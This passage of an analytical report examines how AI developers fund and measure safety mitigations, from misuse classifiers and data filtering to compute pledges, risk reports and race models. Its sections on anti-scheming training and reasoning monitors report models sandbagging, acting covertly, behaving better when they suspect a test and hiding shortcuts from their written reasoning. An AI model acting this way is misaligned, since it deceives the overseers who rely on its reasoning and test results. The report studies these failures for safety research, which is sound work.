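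Some evidence comes from real use. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, in a reply to a critic reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He counts the company's biological safeguards among the measures that have cost it most commercially. Any such account leaves out attempts that went unnoticed. A good classifier can also fail in ways that attacking it would not reveal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document of that name, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised a past chemical and biological risk rating for the worse.

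### Removing dangerous material from training data

Unlike classifiers, data filtering could still help after someone else has obtained a model's weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their filter first checks each document against a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checks the rest and discards those it classifies as hazardous. This two-stage filtering used about 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model. A stricter variant skips the classifier and discards every document that the word list catches, around 8 percent of the total, though many of these are presumably harmless.

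The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and the unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on the public version of the test. The filtered models scored poorly, roughly as low as models treated with the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

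Filtering showed a larger advantage when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back into the models. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, probably because they hide what the model knows without erasing it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, a more than tenfold improvement. That is impressive for a measure that adds less than 1 percent to the cost of training. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the models originally, so the experiment cannot show how well they would resist a well-funded group with much more relevant text.

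The models were also small even for 2025, with 6.9 billion parameters. A much more capable model might work out the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in, and this experiment could not have detected that. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information that appears in its input, for instance from a search tool. Agents in 2026 routinely have such tools. A technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material helped with this weakness, but none of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks. Tests of unrelated abilities are also a poor guide to how much filtering hinders legitimate users, since the people most likely to miss the deleted knowledge are vaccine researchers and other biologists.

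### Training against covert behaviour

Classifiers for weapons questions and filtering virology out of training data would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. For misalignment, the most informative before-and-after experiment is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, a model learns that scoring too well in chemistry would prevent its release, and the researchers check whether it starts deliberately giving wrong answers.

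In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training", researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote a short set of principles against covert action and trained models to recall and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

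However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more often after the training. The researchers showed that this belief made the models act covertly less often. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction a of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. If r is its rate of covert action when it suspects nothing, then the measured rate is

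(1 − a) × r.

After training, the measured rate of covert actions fell to 0.4 percent. If the rate in situations that the model took to be real had stayed at 13 percent, the model must have recognised about 97 percent of the tests and avoided covert actions in all of them. That seems too high for a model of that generation, so a good part of the gain is probably real. But if it recognised 80 percent of the tests, its rate in situations that it took to be real would be 2 percent, five times the published figure, which would mean many covert actions for a model that performs millions of tasks.

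Later work has not solved the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the possibility that this awareness had weakened the evidence from alignment tests. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. She also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Researchers can make tests more realistic, but a model that is better at real tasks is also likely to be better at recognizing artificial ones.

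### Reading a model's written reasoning

Schoen and colleagues could study this confound only because o3 and o4-mini write out their reasoning before they act. METR relied on the same kind of text to learn why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reading this text takes little effort compared with most other ways of discovering a model's intentions, and an automated monitor can do much of the reading. But the text is useful only as long as it reflects what the model is doing.

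*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its precautions for a new model, describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed a larger share of the shortcuts, even as the drop in open discussion made the model look better behaved.

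Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy needs almost no compute, but a developer that sees a model planning to cheat must resist the most obvious way to train the plan out of it. Accidents can also defeat the policy, at Google and elsewhere. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, says in a section heading that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

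The Google figures come from one company's description of one run, and they concern shortcuts, which are much less serious than catastrophic failures. They also depend on Google having another way to detect shortcuts that the model did not report. Detection is feasible when a shortcut leaves traces in the finished work, but much harder for a hidden goal that the model has not yet acted on. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

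### Low risk, but for what reason?

Each of these studies looks at one mitigation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* tries to assess the combined effect, and it rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The first of its eight supporting claims is that the models, whatever their goals, are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern alignment and safeguards, and these are weaker for the harder cases. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from pervasive, undetected misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be.

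Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that risk from the models of July 2026 had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that the public version leaves out, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

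To see what this implies, break the risk from misalignment into three factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(safeguards fail) × P(capable enough),

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the factors are 20 percent, 50 percent and 1 percent. The product is one in a thousand, which many people would call low. If better models raise the last factor to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 5 percent. Mitigations in training mostly reduce the first factor, and safeguards reduce the second. Capability research pushes up the third, and the METR reviewers' agreement rested mainly on that one.

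The review does not show that the mitigations fail, because weak models barely test them. But a record without catastrophes also gives a developer little reason to think its present mitigations will be enough for the next generation of models. This strengthens the case for doing the research early, while models' limited capabilities still provide protection.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company has since promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The review concerns misalignment, so it is not evidence against the classifiers and filters that guard against misuse.

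Other assessments suggest that the margin is shrinking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was "very low", partly because their capabilities were limited. Better mitigations can lower a developer's estimate of risk, but by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of research.

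### Could partial safety make things worse?

Most people would conclude that developers should improve their mitigations as fast as they can. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle asks whether it is "a climb to Armageddon", offer an argument against doing so. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now. They think that AI safety may be like the chalk, and set out four premises:

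1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common Decency: we should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. A "failure" here means something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face would not count. The argument also doesn't apply to every safety measure, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels do not become more dangerous over time.

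One of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider is optimism, which rejects Certain Failure. Optimists must show that safety will improve faster than danger grows, because if safety work only made disasters rarer, the longer wait would make the next one worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve fast enough, partly because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety needs ever finer control, whereas destruction needs hardly any, and that even if AI strengthened both equally, chance fluctuations would sooner or later favour harm.

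Imperfect safety does not make failure certain. If the chance of a failure were 10 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, there would be about an 81 percent chance that none ever happened. But if the chance never fell below 1 percent a year, a failure within a century would be more likely than not. The premise therefore depends on whether human fallibility keeps the annual risk above some floor. An unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier is the kind of lapse that might do so. Cappelen and colleagues argue for such a floor mostly by analogy, such as to the difficulty of hitting an ever smaller bullseye, and do not estimate how high it is.

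The size of the harm also matters, because expected damage is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. A safety measure that halves the probability increases expected damage only if it more than doubles the harm. But if the potential harm doubled every year, halving the risk each year would only keep expected damage constant. Extinction would limit this doubling, though Cappelen and colleagues suggest that there may be worse outcomes.

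Their second kind of reply, which they call mitigation, challenges Getting Worse. It covers only measures that limit the damage once a failure occurs, like a net under the climber. They answer that damage is harder to undo than to prevent, and that such measures may also shift the timing of failures. A wider spread of possible dates can increase the expected damage even if the average date stays the same. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of harm, whereas an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. They concede, however, that they don't object to ordinary measures such as developing an antiviral against a known threat, unless these encourage faster development of powerful AI. They also admit that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell.

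Holists look beyond the first failure. Some hope that people will learn from it, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies again as AI becomes more powerful afterwards. Others think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a dangerous gamble. A third group points out that later disasters count too. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept the example but question whether AI is similar, since making AI look safer might attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner. They concede that the overall effect is complicated in such cases. Once later disasters count, the power of AI at its first failure no longer reliably indicates how bad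 the overall outcome will be.

The Comparison premise is the one most relevant to developers, and whether it holds depends on what they do with the safety they gain. Some mitigations clearly do lead to wider deployment. Sharma and colleagues say that they want safeguards that "enable the wide deployment of LLMs with advanced scientific capabilities", and training on human feedback helped turn language models into a mass product. The premise is plausible if a developer uses every improvement in safety to justify a stronger model or a wider release. But it fails if the developer holds capabilities steady while improving its safeguards, so pacing is a better answer to the argument than optimism.

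The argument also applies less to mitigations that reduce the harm a model of a given power can do, such as filtering out virology or preparing society for an outbreak. It applies more to Google's accidental penalty, which removed visible warnings while much of the behaviour continued out of sight. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research, restrictions on hardware and a move away from certain kinds of safety work as possible policy consequences. Only the last would reduce mitigation research, and their own concessions suggest that it should spare the kinds that limit damage.

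## What have developers promised, and what do they devote to it?

Developers began promising mitigation research well before outsiders could measure how much of it they did, and they have rarely promised a specific amount. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to "prioritize" research on societal risks, but the examples given are everyday harms involving bias, discrimination and privacy. For AI safety research, which is the most relevant to catastrophe, they promised only to advance work in areas such as interpretability and making models harder to misuse.

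The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further. The signatories included all seven companies from the White House list, as well as xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. They also promised to keep investing in their ability to assess risks and make mitigations effective, and to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping the commitments. The thresholds tie research to a result, since a company whose mitigations fall short must either improve them or hold the model back. But each company chooses its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

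Later promises follow the same pattern. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments, one of which was to advance research on frontier safety. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and to have independent auditors and a board committee check the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

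A promise to "advance" research is hard to break, because a company with two safety researchers can claim to be keeping it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to score 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments, using what each had made public. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, although according to former staff it had by then failed to keep the only promise in the field that specified a figure.

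### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said that such systems could pose an existential risk and that it had no solution for controlling them. It promised the team's effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

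*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but leadership routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources thought the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said it had existed from the beginning.

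OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant a fifth of the July 2023 compute in each of four years, or 5 percent a year. One source suggested that it could even have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated OpenAI for *The New Yorker*, in an article that Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of the investigation, reports that the team received between 1 and 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. OpenAI was therefore on schedule under the loosest reading when it closed the team, which suggests that reading the promise so loosely makes it worth little.

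OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date," so the pledge became a smaller share of its total compute as the company acquired more. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, and about 17 times as much two years later. A fifth of the 2023 stock is roughly 20,000 chips, or 1.2 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. The true figure depends on whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

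Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until "we finally reached a breaking point" (quoted by BTW Media). He thought OpenAI should devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, and Goldman (2024) reported that the company would fold the team's work into its wider research.

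Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to rely more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. This approach is defensible and resembles Amodei's argument that researchers learn most from capable models. But testing large models also requires chips, so the approach doesn't resolve the complaint about them. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge.

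In August 2024 Altman restated the promise in new terms, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as what the company had said in July 2023. The new wording promised much more computing power, since a fifth of OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 20,000 under the old wording. But "safety efforts" can cover far more than research on controlling superintelligence. If OpenAI counted its classifiers, its monitoring and the alignment training of its products, it might reach 20 percent without giving any more to the kind of work that Superalignment had done. Altman also did not say how the 20 percent would be calculated, although the dispute over the first pledge had shown the need for a method.

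### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, was to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised the old policy as a pledge that if Anthropic came to believe it could not control its models, it "would stop building them". A company bound by such a promise must finish the necessary safety research before it can continue, whatever share of its budget that takes.

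In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), the new policy also warns that some future mitigations may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. Anthropic instead promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with room for outside review, and set dated goals for its safety work. One goal was the automated method for finding jailbreaks, which it declared finished in October.

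The new promises are easier to keep, and in some ways easier to check, because an outsider can see whether a report has appeared. But a missed goal no longer stops anything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same refusal to slow down unilaterally in the company's share-offering documents. He also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, to make the company sound normal.

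Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does contain one commitment that is harder for the company to revise than a policy. It describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty sets no minimum for research. Anthropic's actions also provide some evidence that it prioritizes safety. Gan cites its statement to investors that, to give its safety work time to catch up, it has launched some models late and restricted access to some at first. Such delays cost money but would not appear in any measure of research spending.

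### Six percent of research compute

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI systems used about 12 percent.

The 6 percent figure comes from a rough method. According to its filing, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it had no standing accounts of safety compute to consult. Gan describes the figure as resting on best-effort labels for a single week, and those labels are subject to all the difficulties of telling safety research from capability research. If one in twenty of the other projects had been labeled "safety" instead, and they were of average size, the share would have been nearly 11 percent.

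A week is also short compared with the months it takes to train a large model. Suppose safety experiments use a steady 6 units of compute, and other research uses 94 during a large training run. When the run ends, 34 of those 94 units move to serving the finished model. Safety's share of research compute then rises from 6 to 9 percent, although safety experiments use no more compute than before. A share averaged over a year would be much more informative. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing, and repeated measurements would show whether the numbers do change.

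The company's main caution is that its share of compute does not directly represent its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, emphasizes this point. The caution is fair, since testing a finished model for deception may take a few hundred chips, while training its successor may take a hundred thousand. But people can also use it to excuse almost any figure, and the Superalignment researchers said that a lack of compute was what limited them.

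How far the caution can stretch the figure is a matter of arithmetic. Let f be safety's share of research staff, and let k be the compute that a safety researcher uses relative to a colleague in capability research. Safety's share of research compute is then

fk / (fk + 1 − f).

If everyone uses the same amount of compute, 6 percent of the compute means 6 percent of the staff. If each safety researcher uses a quarter as much as a colleague, it means about 20 percent of the staff, and if each uses a tenth as much, it means 39 percent. Anthropic could narrow this range a great deal by publishing a headcount with its compute figure.

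### From research compute to all compute

The 6 percent refers only to research and development. Calculating safety's share of all Anthropic's compute also requires knowing how that compute is split between research and serving customers. Gan has collected estimates of this split by Epoch AI and bounds on it from Anthropic's own accounts.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What the share includes |
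|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

Gan derives the last two rows from the filing, according to which compute for paying customers was at most 38 percent of the total in 2025 and 27 percent in early 2026. The remainder, at least 73 percent in early 2026, includes free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models, so it overstates the share spent on research. It overstates the share spent on safety even more, because it includes nearly everything else along with most safety work.

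If research took between 60 and 73 percent of Anthropic's compute in July, safety work took between 3.6 and 4.4 percent of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's spending on compute and infrastructure for the first half of the year. If safety work took the same share in those months, its compute would have cost roughly $320 million to $390 million, or a little over 2 percent of revenue. That is a small part of the company's compute, but roughly 800 to 1,000 times the value of the computing credits that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

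The result is very close to the 4 percent that Dean and Larsen's hypothetical breakdown gives to research with little effect on capability. Such research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research of any kind, or 5.9 percent of the research total. The similarity doesn't confirm their breakdown, since they may well have built it around Anthropic's figure.

For OpenAI, the estimates in the table combine safety research with all other research. In August 2026, when it paused some frontier training after the summer's incidents, the company said that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is different from the 20 percent that OpenAI once promised. A 20 percent overhead is one sixth of the combined total, and it applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. More importantly, running a monitor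 is a safeguard, not research. It may protect people more than most research does, but it does not produce a better monitor or show whether the current one can be fooled.

### One company, five safety shares

The unit used to measure safety effort can matter more than the difference between companies. A hypothetical developer has 1,000 research staff, 200 of whom work on safety. Each safety researcher uses a quarter as much compute as each of the other researchers. Each employee costs $1 million a year, and research compute costs $5 billion a year, which is 60 percent of the company's compute spending. Safety researchers publish one paper every two years on average, while the others, whose findings are trade secrets, publish one every twenty. Safety then accounts for 20 percent of research staff, about 8 percent of spending on research staff and compute, 6 percent of research compute, 3.5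 percent of all compute, and 71 percent of published papers.

| Unit | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Published papers | 71% |
| Research staff | 20% |
| Research budget | 8% |
| Research compute | 6% |
| All compute | 3.5% |

All five numbers describe the same company in the same year. Its press office could say that most of its published research is about safety, while a critic could say that 96 percent of its compute goes to other things. If the company had promised a third of its research to safety without saying how that would be measured, safety's share of its papers would be twice what it promised, but safety's share of its spending would be only a quarter of what it promised.

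### Counting papers

Of the things developers devote to this research, papers are the easiest for outsiders to count. In 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched the publications of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents and sorted them by approach, mainly to find gaps. Few or no papers dealt with the safety of interactions among many AI agents, for instance, and they doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to study it. Two years later, an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents showed why this gap mattered. The study covers an earlier generation of models and is a poor guide to what companies publish now.

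*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the share of developers' research that concerns safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to estimate, from the titles alone, how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time and found that Anthropic's had fallen steadily, OpenAI's had risen, and DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

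That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so in an average year reclassifying a single title would move its share by 17 percentage points, and Finke acknowledges that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Readers of the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* also pointed out that the count omitted Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety research appears. If the main site carried 20 posts in a year, 8 of them on safety, and the alignment blog carried 15 more safety posts, the measured share would be 40 percent when the real share was 66 percent. An apparent decline could therefore mean only that safety researchers had started posting on the other blog. Finke agreed that a second version should include the alignment blog's posts.

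DeepMind's figure has the opposite problem, because the company publishes a great deal of ordinary science, such as work on biology, which lowers the safety share but doesn't reflect its priorities for frontier models. None of the three companies publishes most of its research on making language models more capable, so the total amount of frontier research is unknown. A company that kept more of its capability research secret would therefore appear to devote a larger share of its work to safety. One commenter argued that the fraction of frontier-model work that is about safety matters most, and that it can't be calculated from public data.

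Finke also reports hearsay that may be more informative than the curve. DeepMind safety researchers he knows say they have more trouble than their peers elsewhere getting resources or permission to publish.

### Counting people

Headcounts avoid the problem of secrecy, but most of those available are old and concern OpenAI. Its Superalignment team had about 25 members, roughly 3 percent of the company's 770 or so employees in late 2023. OpenAI had other safety teams, so this figure understates the share of staff working on safety. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, reducing their number from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. Staff also had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, according to Fortune's sources.

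Headcount also becomes a less useful measure of effort as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is partly a self-assessment, since Claude both studied the tasks and graded how far it had automated them. But if it is roughly right, a team of ten with a large budget for AI agents may now do more safety research than a team of fifty without one, and compute is a better measure of effort than it was in 2023.

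The same release gives a rare indication of how much human attention one mitigation gets. An automated system that reviews what Anthropic's agents have done flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and people look at roughly the 50 ranked most urgent, or one in 2,000. That might be enough if the automated ranking is good, since most flags are probably false alarms, but METR's reviewers had doubts about the company's monitoring.

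### Grading companies

None of these counts include Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does. Finke recommends the index as a much better version of his own exercise. A panel of outside experts grades each company on matters such as its risk assessments, safety framework and plans for controlling very capable systems, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) were all in the D range. No company scored above a D for its preparations against existential risk. The summer 2026 edition's assessment of the companies' safety frameworks is hardly more favorable.

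The index is a broader comparison than a count of titles, but it doesn't directly measure the resources a company devotes to safety research. A company can improve its grade by publishing a framework or answering the questionnaire, neither of which takes much compute or many researchers. The institute that chose the questions also campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. The lowest grades are especially hard to interpret. DeepSeek, for example, may do very little safety research, or it may do a moderate amount and publish little about it in a form that the panel could use.

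## What pushes a developer towards or away from mitigation research?

Even a developer whose executives fear a catastrophe has a financial reason to do too little about it, because other people would bear most of the loss. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality. Rivals can make the problem worse, and courts, customers, investors and staff can reduce it.

### Who bears the loss

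Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion. A catastrophe involving one of its models would do $4 trillion of damage to other people and would cost the company $200 billion in lost business. A mitigation would cut the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point. Society's expected gain is then

0.001 × $4.2 trillion = $4.2 billion,

while the company's own expected gain is only 0.001 × $200 billion, or $200 million. If the mitigation costs $500 million, society should clearly want it, and the company loses money by buying it.

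Liability makes the mitigation worth more to the company, but the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. Having to pay for all the damage would bankrupt it. The table shows what the mitigation would be worth to it in that case.

| What the company expects after a catastrophe | Value of the mitigation to the company | Buys it for $500 million? | Buys it for $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
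| No liability | $200 million | No | No |
| A one-in-four chance of full liability | $400 million | No | No |
| Certain liability, limited by bankruptcy | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| Insurance priced to the full damage | $4.2 billion | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes a company whose insurer covers everything and lowers the premium as the risk falls. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier developers should be required to carry insurance against catastrophes, because insurers would then enforce minimum mitigations. It also argues that a race for market dominance distorts how much care a company takes, much as the prospect of insolvency does. But an insurer would have to price a risk that nobody can estimate well, and might itself go bankrupt if it had to pay out $4 trillion. After the largest catastrophes Bostrom had in mind, no court or insurer would be left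 to compensate anyone.

Published safety research creates a second externality, a beneficial one. Suppose a finding costs $100 million to produce and saves each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. Together they save $200 million, but a developer that does the work alone is $60 million worse off, so each would rather wait for another to do it. Keeping the finding secret doesn't solve this unless the developer can charge more for its safer product, because it still saves only $40 million. But customers and regulators may blame the whole industry for one company's disaster. That gives a developer some reason to share better safeguards with its rivals, but not better training methods, which may partly explain why developers publish much more of their safety research than of their capability research.

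### Racing to the precipice

Competition also discourages caution, because a company that spends on safety may lose to one that does not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's study of compute, splits the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for profit, the hazard that a company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize of being ahead. Most race models are about the contest, whereas liability acts mainly on the hazard.

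*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it regards losing as no better than a disaster.

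Suppose that everyone's capability is public, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can draw level by choosing s − Δ, and a hair less will win. Winning at that level is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the leader keeps its place only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), that is, s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as this allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, it can reach a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

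If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety changes the winner only if the race happens to be extremely close, but it raises the risk of disaster in every race the team would have won anyway. Teams therefore have less reason to cut corners, and do so less. Information about capability raises the danger because teams can then see when the race is close, which is when cutting corners can help them win. It also lets a leader who is far ahead cut fewer corners, but this benefit is limited because a team cannot be more than completely safe.

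Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of disaster in each case. The table applies them with µ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
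| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

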